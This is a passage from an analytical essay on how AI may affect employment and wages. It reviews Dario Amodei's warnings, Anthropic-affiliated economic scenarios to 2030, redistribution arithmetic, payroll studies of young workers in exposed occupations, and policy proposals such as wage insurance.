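In a footnote to the June essay, Amodei summarised this argument by saying that the pace of AI may overwhelm both comparative advantage and the Jevons paradox. That summary understates his case. In January he said that speed alone doesn't stop labour markets from recovering and only makes the transition more painful. If speed were the only problem, temporary help would be enough, though it might have to be generous. The case for permanent income support depends on AI's breadth and gap-filling, because only these would leave people with no other work to move to.

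Amodei also answers people who expect slow adoption or a shift to physical work. He writes that slow adoption would give people more time, and that powerful AI would speed up robotics. He is less certain about jobs in which people want a human, but doubts there are enough of them to employ nearly everyone. Economists at Anthropic put more weight on slow adoption. Anton Korinek, who leads the company's research on the economics of transformative AI, pointed out in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even astonishingly capable AI will not affect the economy unless people use it.

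On 5 May 2026, five weeks before the June essay, Amodei himself used the Jevons argument on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their working day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presented this as a change in Amodei's message and suggested that he had either updated his views or found it useful to sound more optimistic.

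The change was smaller than that. Amodei had used the same 90% example in January to describe a stage that comes before the decline. In May, Lichtenberg reported, he added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption". Still, an audience that heard only the first part of his May remarks would have heard a much more cheerful forecast than the one in either essay.

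### The range of economic models

Whether the optimists or Amodei are right depends on how much work AI takes over, how much cheaper it makes that work, and how quickly people find other jobs. In the framework, Anthropic notes that the outcomes in economists' models range from modest growth to a doubling of output while wages collapse. Two papers from 2024 are at opposite ends of that range.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that within ten years AI would affect work worth about 5% of the economy and cut the cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. If that is right, neither the growth nor the job losses in Amodei's argument will happen on a large scale.

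Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled an economy in which computers take over human tasks in order of complexity. If some tasks always remain too complex for computers, and automation is slow enough for investment to keep up, wages can rise indefinitely. If there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do, computers eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall before that point if automation outpaces investment, because too many workers compete for the remaining tasks.

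In September 2026 Korinek, Jones and three other economists published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. It models the American economy from then to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, and the resulting scenarios cover most of this range. The economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not think current data rules any of them out.

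They divide workers into two groups. About 62% are in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest, such as electricians, cooks and drivers, do work that AI does not affect directly. AI either helps cognitive workers with a task or does the task alone. When it works alone, the money that used to pay for the labour goes to the owners of capital. Employers then want fewer cognitive workers, but pay in those occupations falls only gradually, so employers lay people off. The other occupations are hiring, but a laid-off accountant can't immediately become an electrician, so unemployment rises while people search for new jobs.

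| Assumptions for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | More than 100% |
| Part of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

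The third row is the product of the first two. Korinek and colleagues also assume that changing occupation is harder in the more disruptive scenarios. In normal times, an unemployed person's search for work in the other group of occupations is about 17% as effective as a search in their own. The figure falls to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one. The last two figures are largely guesses, because AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure them.

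| Results for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
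| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, though the gain arrives sooner. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than in any year of the 1990s boom, yet unemployment stays below 5%. The labour share falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as in the four decades after 1980. Only the extreme scenario resembles what Amodei has in mind, with growth within the 10–20% a year that he has suggested may be possible. Even in that scenario, AI does less than a third of all work, whereas he expects it eventually to be able to do everything.

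Korinek and colleagues also had a polling firm ask 10,980 American adults in August what they expected of AI, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment at 4.6%. About 30% expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time for such tasks at least in half.

The three scenarios are nearly the same until the end of 2027. If the extreme scenario occurs, most of the damage will appear within about two years, which leaves Congress little time to design a new system of income support. This is a reason to prepare early, as Amodei wants, even if one doubts his forecast.

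### A smaller share of a larger economy

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls by a quarter in under four years. Workers as a whole nevertheless earn about what they would have earned without AI, because the economy is so much larger. If GDP without AI is 100, workers receive 60. With AI, GDP is 132.4 and workers receive 45.2% of it:

0.452 × 132.4 ≈ 60

Average pay is 9.7% higher, but about 8% fewer people have jobs, so total pay is nearly unchanged. Almost all of the extra income goes to owners of capital, who receive about 73 instead of 40.

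The economist Alex Tabarrok had made the general point days earlier on his blog, in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). Labour income is GDP multiplied by the labour share, so workers can receive a smaller share and still have more money. He starts from an economy in which GDP per person would grow by 2% a year without AI and labour would receive 60% of it. On those assumptions, the growth needed to keep labour income where it would otherwise have been after ten years is:

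required growth = 1.02 × (60% ÷ new labour share)^(1/10) − 1

| Labour share after ten years | Growth per person needed each year |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 3.9% |
| 45% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 9.3% |
| 15% | 17.2% |

Offsetting a drop in the labour share to 45% would take growth of 5% a year, which is very high for a rich country but far below the rate in the extreme scenario. Tabarrok concludes that a collapse in the labour share probably wouldn't require the massive redistribution that many people expect. When Anthropic's model appeared, Tabarrok (2026) extended its scenarios to ten years in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* and found that workers as a whole would need a net transfer only in the modest scenario, where growth is too weak to make up for their smaller share.

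Amodei's arithmetic is right, and it corrects a common mistake. The ten-year extension is less reliable. Korinek and colleagues stopped at 2030 largely because they had left out advances in robotics, which are likely to matter more each year.

Tabarrok and Amodei also use different standards. Tabarrok asks what it would take to leave workers no worse off than they would have been without AI, while Amodei wants everyone to share in the benefits. In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger and workers as a group get almost none of the increase, which meets Tabarrok's standard but clearly fails Amodei's. There is also a political concern. Forethought points out that people who worry about the labour share approaching zero often worry about who will have influence over the future, and higher wages would not settle that.

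### Who would lose

There can be very large losses even if the total is unchanged. The table divides the extreme scenario's income among three groups, again with GDP in an economy without AI set at 100. The figures are rounded.

| Income in 2030 | Without AI | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive occupations | 37 | 26 |
| Other occupations | 23 | 34 |
| Owners of capital | 40 | 73 |

Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%, because wages are lower and there are 21.5% fewer jobs. In a labour force of 170 million, that would mean about 22 million fewer cognitive jobs, 8 million more jobs in other occupations and 14 million more people unemployed. Although total pay across all occupations holds steady, an electrician would do very well while a laid-off bookkeeper would lose out.

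Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the income lost by workers in cognitive occupations would cost about 9% of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. The economy's gain is nearly three times the loss, so it would be enough to fund the transfers. But no government has made transfers on this scale in response to a new technology. American regions that lost factories to Chinese competition got little compensation, even though the country could have afforded it.

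The 9% could be too high or too low. It measures the income lost by occupations rather than by people, and some people who leave cognitive work will earn more elsewhere. But in the model, anyone who changes occupation immediately earns the going wage in the new one. In reality, displaced workers who find new jobs typically take pay cuts of 10–20%, and those who change occupation lose the most.

Tabarrok thinks the model overstates the problem, partly because occupations can shrink without layoffs, as accountants retire and young people choose nursing instead. But he says retirement would not do much by 2030 and would matter more over ten years. If careers last about 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, or about 9% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Even if employers replaced none of them, that would cover less than half of the 21.5% fall in cognitive jobs.

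He also suggests moving taxes from wages to consumption. Workers pay all of a tax on wages, but if they do 45% of the spending, they pay only 45% of a consumption tax. Shifting taxes worth 5% of GDP would then leave workers better off by 2.75% of GDP. Workers would gain less at first, because owners of capital who suddenly become richer are likely to save much of the money. The shift would also do little for people without wages, as Tabarrok acknowledges.

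His historical examples are less convincing. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, which shows that Congress can act quickly, but that spending was temporary and less than a third of the amount needed here. Britain spent about 5% of GDP on compensation when it abolished slavery, but this was a single settlement paid to slave owners. Governments can evidently find the money for people with political power, but it is unclear whether displaced office workers would have enough political power to secure it.

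### When wages would fall

Average wages rise in all three scenarios, but this depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong. The most important is how readily the economy can add capital, such as data centres. If AI needs more computing power than companies can build, the price of using it rises and its owners collect gains that would otherwise have gone to workers. In the model, the effect on the average wage is approximately:

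change in wage ≈ share of work done with AI × gain on that work − ⅔ × rise in the price of using capital

The ⅔ is the ratio of capital's starting share of income (40%) to labour's (60%). In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of the work, with a gain of 0.45 in logarithms (the 57% in the table). That would raise wages by about 5.4% if the price of capital stayed the same. But the price rises by about 4.6%, which reduces the wage gain by roughly 3 points, to about 2%.

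Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in what its users pay. If it grew by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher. If capital were available without limit at the usual price, the average wage would be 30% higher. Nobody knows which figure is right for data centres, and the answer determines whether the average wage rises or falls.

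Wages can also fall if AI is just cheap enough to replace people at some tasks but barely better than they are. Workers then lose all their pay for those tasks, and the economy gains very little. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" technology. Korinek and colleagues modelled a case that combined the substantial scenario's growth in AI with the extreme scenario's disruption and a limited supply of capital. GDP was 7.2% higher, but total labour income was about 7% lower, and compensating cognitive workers would have used up 84% of the economy's gain. Amodei largely passes over this case, which is the strongest reason not to rely on growth to solve the problem.

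How cognitive workers fare depends heavily on how fast their pay adjusts. In the main version of the extreme scenario, their wage moves halfway each year toward the level at which employers would keep them all. If their wage hardly moved, it would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If it adjusted at once, it would be 42% lower, and the unemployment rate for all workers would be only 3.1%.

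That last result is a serious problem for Anthropic's tiers, which depend mainly on the unemployment rate. Most office workers could lose two-fifths of their expected pay while the country remained in the baseline economy by that measure. Even the main version of the extreme scenario, with unemployment at 11.9%, might count only as tier 2, because tier 3 begins above any historical peak and the monthly rate passed 14% in April 2020. These scenarios are a good reason to give wages and the labour share their own thresholds.

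The large gains for electricians and cooks depend on the assumption that AI will not automate physical work before 2030. Those gains keep total labour income level in the extreme scenario. If robots also took over much of that work, there would be no such gains to offset other workers' losses. The model also leaves out the further job losses that occur when people without jobs buy less and other businesses then cut staff.

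Wages would collapse completely only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task. As long as capital needs people to make use of it, more capital makes each hour of work more valuable, and wages rise. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell uses the example of hammers: a third one is of little use to someone with two hands. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, considers perfect replacement an extreme assumption, while Amodei evidently finds it plausible in the long run. They disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do, and economic theory can't settle that.

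### Whether growth would pay for the support

Finally, Amodei argues that fast growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that in the extreme scenario "policymakers should get ready to spend."

However, the growth would show up as income from capital, which the United States taxes more lightly than wages. In a paper for the Brookings Institution, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that taxes on labour may bring in less just when the need for redistribution is greatest. If the government took 25% of labour income and 15% of capital income (invented rates), it would collect 21 out of a GDP of 100 without AI, and about 26 in the extreme scenario. The extra 5 would not cover the cost of compensating the cognitive occupations, which is nearly 12. To raise the rest, the government would have to increase the tax on capital income to about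 24%. Owners of capital would still keep about 60% more than they would have without AI.

Growth would make the support affordable, but the tax to fund it would still need political approval. The tax would also need careful design, because one that discouraged companies from building data centres could push the economy towards the version of the scenario in which wages fall.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, disagrees with the premise. ITIF (2026) expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they have before, and advises against changing the tax system on the assumption that labour income will decline. This is reasonable advice about permanent changes made today, but a weaker objection to rules that would take effect only if the labour share or wages fell, since those rules would cost very little if ITIF is right. Dynan,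 Elmendorf and Sheiner, who examined four scenarios for AI's effect on public finances, likewise see special value in policies that work well in several of them.

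## What job data show about AI so far

Economists have job data for the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They have found no sign that AI has reduced overall US employment. They do find that people in their early twenties are losing ground in the occupations most suited to AI, but they disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

Total employment rises and falls for many reasons, so most of the research compares occupations. Economists rank them by exposure, meaning how much of their work AI can do or is already doing, and check whether the more exposed ones have done worse. In an invented example, the number of bookkeepers falls from 100 to 95 while the number of plumbers grows from 100 to 105. If the two occupations would have grown at the same rate without AI, then AI caused the 10-point gap between them.

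But something other than AI may have hurt bookkeepers or helped plumbers. The gap between them also doesn't measure how many people are out of work. If five people who would have become bookkeepers became plumbers instead, the gap would still be 10 points, even though everyone would have a job.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) made this comparison using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The three Stanford economists first published their results in August 2025. Their latest version follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. To measure exposure, they mainly used ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024) of whether a language model could help a person do each task in half the time.

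Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the difference is much larger. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. So where 100 young people worked in exposed occupations in 2022, 89 do now, and 110 would if those occupations had kept pace:

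89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81

This calculation gives the paper's best-known number, a 19% shortfall, which is easy to misread as a 19% fall. It gave 15% on data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations have been leaving or losing their jobs less often than in 2022. The problem is hard to see because layoff counts don't include graduates who were never hired. These graduates usually can't claim unemployment insurance either, since it requires a record of earlier earnings.

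One result points more directly to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on what people do with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model from those where they mostly work on tasks with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but showed no such decline in the second. In occupations one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing tasks over, employment growth was about 10% weaker among 22- to 25-year-olds and about 4% weaker among those aged 26 to 30, with almost no difference for people over 40. The fall was also steepest in the states that use Claude most.

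The paper suggests that hiring of young people is weak because AI is best at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate brings to a job, and worse at what people learn on the job. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The link between textbook knowledge and weak hiring is no longer statistically significant once the economists account for how many graduates each occupation employs.

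### What else could explain the gap

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic started to cut back at about the same time. Both changes could have hurt young office workers even without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested such explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth. They used firms they could follow since 2018 and adjusted for other differences between occupations.

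| Adjusted for | Employment growth of workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Interest rates do little to explain the gap because the occupations they hurt most, such as construction, mostly have low exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the harm that higher rates did to software companies. Over-hiring is also a less convincing explanation, because leaving out technology firms and computer occupations changes the results only slightly.

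Education is a more serious challenge. Accounting for it halves the gap, and the last two figures in the table have margins of error of 10 or 11 points, so either could be zero. No more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations have a degree, so the study comes close to comparing graduates' jobs with everyone else's. Anything that has hurt young graduates since 2022, such as schooling lost to the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. Changes in who enters a field can also be mistaken for an effect of AI. If fewer young people train as programmers, there will be fewer young programmers even if employers want as many as before.

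However, adjusting for education may remove part of a real effect if AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat −18 and −9 as the ends of a range.

Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom, and that reversal was complete by November 2022. The gap has kept widening for more than three years since then, long after interest rates peaked. The boom and its reversal therefore can't explain the whole decline, but something was already pulling exposed occupations down before ChatGPT was released. A review of this research for Brookings, the Washington think tank, describes a study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet that found job postings also fell more in exposed occupations, starting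 in 2022.

Finally, the ADP sample has too many large firms and too many people in exposed occupations to represent the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell 13 points behind those in the least exposed. In the survey, they fell 2 points behind, which is within the margin of error. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ sharply in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

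The finding is therefore fairly well supported for young people in office industries but uncertain for young workers in general. AI has probably made it harder to get a first job in some professions, but it may account for only part of the gap.

### Unemployment and the mix of occupations

The ratings that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used describe what AI could do. In March 2026, the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a measure that also accounts for what people use it for. They started with the same ratings of tasks in about 800 occupations and counted a task only if it appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task that people hand over entirely to Claude gets full weight, and one they do together with Claude gets half. If clerks spend 40% of their time on tasks that people hand over entirely and 20% on tasks that people do with Claude, the occupation's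 exposure is 50%.

Of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, a language model could speed up 94%, but people used Claude for only 33%. Computer programmers were the most exposed occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, had no measured exposure. The most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more than this unexposed group and were more likely to be women.

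Massenkoff and McCrory then looked at unemployment in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Since late 2022, the rate for the most exposed quarter of workers has risen very slightly relative to the rate for workers with no exposure, but the rise could easily be chance. Their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point or more. A quarter of the labour force is roughly 42 million people, so about 400,000 people could have lost their jobs to AI without the comparison detecting it. A white-collar recession that raised unemployment in the most exposed group from 3% to 6% would show up clearly.

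They also found a hint of the pattern in the payroll data. Since ChatGPT came out, workers aged 22 to 25 have been about 14% less likely to start a job in an occupation exposed to AI than they were in 2022. This result is barely statistically significant, and some of the people who didn't start such jobs may have taken other jobs or gone back to college.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the same survey to examine the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu thought it might be the first summer in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be visible. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed, but this broader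 rate did not rise significantly either.

These results are more consistent than they seem. A graduate who can't get work as a programmer may take a job in a shop. That lowers employment in an exposed occupation and raises it in a less exposed one, while unemployment stays the same. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%. But employment in every older age group grew over the same period, so young people as a whole did worse than older workers. Some of those who found other work presumably also earn less than they had hoped.

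The Budget Lab at Yale University takes a broader approach and tracks the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each occupation. If clerks went from 30% of workers to 25%, and carers from 10% to 15%, the mix would have changed by 5 points. Large-scale automation should make the mix change unusually fast. Writing for Brookings, the lab's researchers described the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release as broadly stable. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted a newer report in which they called anxiety about AI's effect on today's job market "largely speculative". According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's analysis dated 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment.

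This is good evidence against large job losses. It is much weaker evidence about young people, because a firm that stops hiring junior lawyers and keeps its senior ones still employs lawyers. Young workers in exposed jobs are also a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths held less than 6% of the jobs in the ADP sample in 2022, so an 11% fall in their employment amounts to about 0.6% of all jobs, which would be hard to notice in the national mix.

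### Amodei's warning and McCrory's finding

In July 2026 McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, summed up 18 months of the company's research in an essay on X. He wrote that he and his colleagues saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, compared this with Amodei's May 2025 warning about the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment of 10–20%.

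The two statements are compatible, since McCrory was describing the present and Amodei was predicting a future that runs to May 2030. The early part of that period has already passed without a rise in unemployment, and McCrory doubted that AI would raise it noticeably within the next year. If he is right, unemployment would have to reach Amodei's 10% between the summer of 2027 and the spring of 2030. That would be very fast but not unheard of, because unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in about two years around the 2008 financial crisis.

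The part of Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs is easier to compare with the data. The shortfall for young workers in exposed occupations widened by 4 percentage points in 11 months. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, which is large but less than the half he warned of, and AI may be responsible for only some of it. The trend would have to speed up for Amodei to be right, and it might, since AI is improving quickly.

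McCrory and Amodei differ more in their explanations. McCrory emphasises that AI's abilities are uneven. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation, and people who know a field well get better results from it and recover better from its mistakes. Amodei could accept all of this as a description of 2026. In his account, people do well as long as part of the job is left to them, and their pay falls only when nothing is left. Both would expect healthy employment today, so it can't settle which of them is right about 2030.

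OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, disputed the warning. "We've seen no evidence of this," he said on a podcast in June 2025, as Semafor reported. He said OpenAI worked with businesses of every kind and had yet to see them replacing entry-level jobs wholesale. He was right about wholesale replacement, which still hasn't happened. But a supplier can't easily see the jobs its customers never advertise, and two months later the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* presented evidence of slower hiring. Lightcap also had a commercial reason to reassure employers, just as Amodei's critics think Amodei has one to alarm them.

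### The job market in autumn 2026

The latest official figures show very little hiring and little unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November. Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026 and only 47,000 a month over the last three months, according to Xinhua. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so the average worker's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier.

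AI is not an obvious cause of November's job losses. Rainey reported that the largest were in leisure and hospitality, which lost 31,000 jobs, and in transport and warehousing, which lost 13,000. Cooks and bartenders are among the workers with no measured exposure to AI. Financial firms, which are much more exposed, cut 5,000 jobs. Investment in AI helped manufacturing add 13,000. Rainey also quoted the economist Carl Weinberg, who called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because he thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

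White-collar work looks weaker over a longer period. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. If white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would now be about 1.5 million more white-collar jobs.

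The 700,000 is the more reliable number. The 1.5 million depends on the assumption that growth would have continued at the old rate for years, and the researchers point to interest rates and pandemic over-hiring as other possible causes. The decline also began less than five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it. Still, the researchers think employers are failing to hire people rather than laying them off, which matches the payroll data.

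### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Counts of AI layoffs get more attention than they deserve. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes the best-known count. In 2025, employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced, or just under 5%. But American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, most without an announcement.

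An employer's explanation for layoffs is weak evidence of whether AI caused them. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient, which critics call "AI washing". A company that is replacing people with AI may keep quiet to avoid bad publicity. Some companies also cut staff to pay for data centres, which makes AI the reason for the layoffs even if it does none of the work those employees did. Amazon, which was investing heavily in AI, blamed bureaucracy for one round of mass layoffs, and Fortune thought the Yale findings somewhat supported that explanation.

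Government records are a better source. A study of California unemployment claims by Benjamin Hyman and others, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI. This is one of the few signs so far that AI might be causing people to lose their jobs.

Customer service is a good place to look for such losses because it ranks just behind programming in Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that early-career employment has fallen substantially in occupations including customer support and software development. Across exposed occupations, though, they attribute the decline to weaker hiring rather than to more people leaving or losing their jobs.

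### What the Anthropic Economic Index can show

Anthropic began publishing its Economic Index in February 2025. The company has Claude sort samples of its own conversations by task, match the tasks to occupations, and judge whether the user was handing the task over or working on it with the model. No government survey has such detailed data on what people ask AI to do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the data to separate the two kinds of use. Their finding about handing tasks over held up when they switched from the March 2025 data to three later releases, but the pattern for working together was less consistent.

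The index cannot show whether anyone lost a job, because a conversation in which someone hands over a task looks the same whether that person then works fewer hours, takes on more clients or is dismissed. If bookkeeping grows from 1% to 2% of Claude conversations, bookkeepers may be handing over their work, small firms that never had a bookkeeper may be asking for advice, or Anthropic may have won customers from OpenAI. Claude's users also don't represent workers in general, since a large share are programmers.

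Anthropic accepts part of this, and says in the framework that one company's data "cannot tell the whole story". In May, in a research agenda for its in-house institute, it promised more detailed and more frequent data releases and a monthly survey about how people see AI affecting their work. It hopes these will act as an early warning of major disruption (Anthropic, 2026). A survey would help to connect use with jobs, but an early warning from a company with a stake in the answer will still need checking against public data.

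### Better statistics and reporting duties

The framework's measurement proposals address gaps in the available data. The best evidence on young workers comes from a private company's records, which other researchers can't freely inspect, though the Stanford team updates its main results every month on a public website. The Current Population Survey is public but too small to follow a narrow age group in a few occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal would be frequent data on every job in the country, including the worker's age and occupation.

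Employers in the United States already report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation. Adding occupation to these reports would be more useful than another survey, though it would put some burden on small firms. Anthropic doesn't specifically mention this option. It wants its proposed surveys on AI to focus on what officials can observe directly, such as how much firms use AI and how productive their workers are at different levels of use.

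Anthropic also wants reporting requirements for AI companies and for the firms that use AI. The requirements for AI companies are easier to design. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had to publish usage by industry and task in a common format, researchers could tell whether a change in Claude's data came from the economy or from Claude's market share. The companies would have to protect their customers' privacy and would probably resist disclosing commercial information, but Anthropic has already shown that a version of this reporting is possible.

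Employers' answers about AI depend largely on the question. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies filing mass-layoff notices whether automation such as AI was a cause. Bloomberg found in early 2026 that none had said yes. Perhaps none had replaced anyone with AI, but they had nothing to gain from admitting it. Layoff notices would also miss the main effect economists have found so far, which is that firms hire fewer young people.

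In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. Counting unfilled vacancies would be an improvement, but employers would still have to judge whether AI was the cause, which economists can't determine even with millions of payroll records. It would be more useful to have firms report facts such as how many people they hired in each occupation and age group and how much they spent on AI. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, and Darrell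 West of Brookings told Xinhua that he expects them to pursue job incentives and training.

The last proposal is the small government unit for tracking AI, which would also test whether institutions such as unemployment insurance could cope with a shock. Anthropic compares it to the Council of Economic Advisers, which Congress created in 1946 to help manage the postwar economy. The framework gives the unit no budget and no power to demand data from companies. Without that power, it would mostly rely on studies that anyone can already read.

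The unit would also have to decide how much proof it needs before raising an alarm. Four years after ChatGPT's release, economists still can't say what share of young workers' difficulties AI has caused, and a unit that waited for that answer would raise the alarm too late. It would do better to flag sharp falls in hiring or pay in occupations exposed to AI, whatever the cause, and accept some false alarms, because the people affected need work either way.

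## Wage insurance, retention credits and retraining

For an economy where unemployment is still near normal, Anthropic proposes wage insurance, tax credits for employers that keep their staff, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations and better job matching. Researchers have tested some version of each, but mostly on people who had lost work to foreign trade or a recession, or who were already poor. The results may not fully apply to office workers who lose their jobs to AI.

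Wage insurance and retention credits also do little about the clearest problem in the job data, the weak hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. A graduate who has never had a job has no old wage to insure and no employer to keep her on. Training, licensing reform and job matching could help her.

### How wage insurance works

Someone who loses a $60,000 job and is offered one that pays $42,000 has a reason to hold out for something better. But employers often make worse offers to people who have been out of work for months, so holding out can backfire. Wage insurance makes the lower-paid job more attractive by covering part of the difference in pay for a limited time.

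The United States had such a scheme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. According to the State of Michigan's *Re-employment Trade Adjustment Assistance*, it paid half of the difference between the old and new wage, up to $10,000 over two years, to workers aged at least 50 whose new job paid no more than $50,000. Under these rules, a 52-year-old whose wage falls from $60,000 to $42,000 receives $9,000 in the first year and reaches the limit early in the second, when she receives the last $1,000. The scheme replaces $10,000 of the $36,000 in wages she loses over the two years.

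In a footnote to the June essay, Amodei described a more generous version, in which wage insurance pays people the difference between their new and old salaries. That would be the full $36,000 in this case. In the framework, Anthropic describes a temporary, capped payment and gives no figures. The footnote may be loose wording, but paying the whole difference would change people's incentives as well as the cost. The table shows the yearly income of a worker who used to earn $60,000, before any limit on the payments applies.

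| Pay in the new job | Income if the scheme pays half the difference | Income if it pays the whole difference |
|---|---|---|
| $42,000 | $51,000 | $60,000 |
| $46,000 | $53,000 | $60,000 |
| $50,000 | $55,000 | $60,000 |

If wage insurance covers half of a worker's lost pay, she is $2,000 a year better off in a job at $46,000 than in one at $42,000. If it covers all of the loss, she gains nothing from the better-paid job until the payments stop, so an employer could offer her less without making her less likely to accept.

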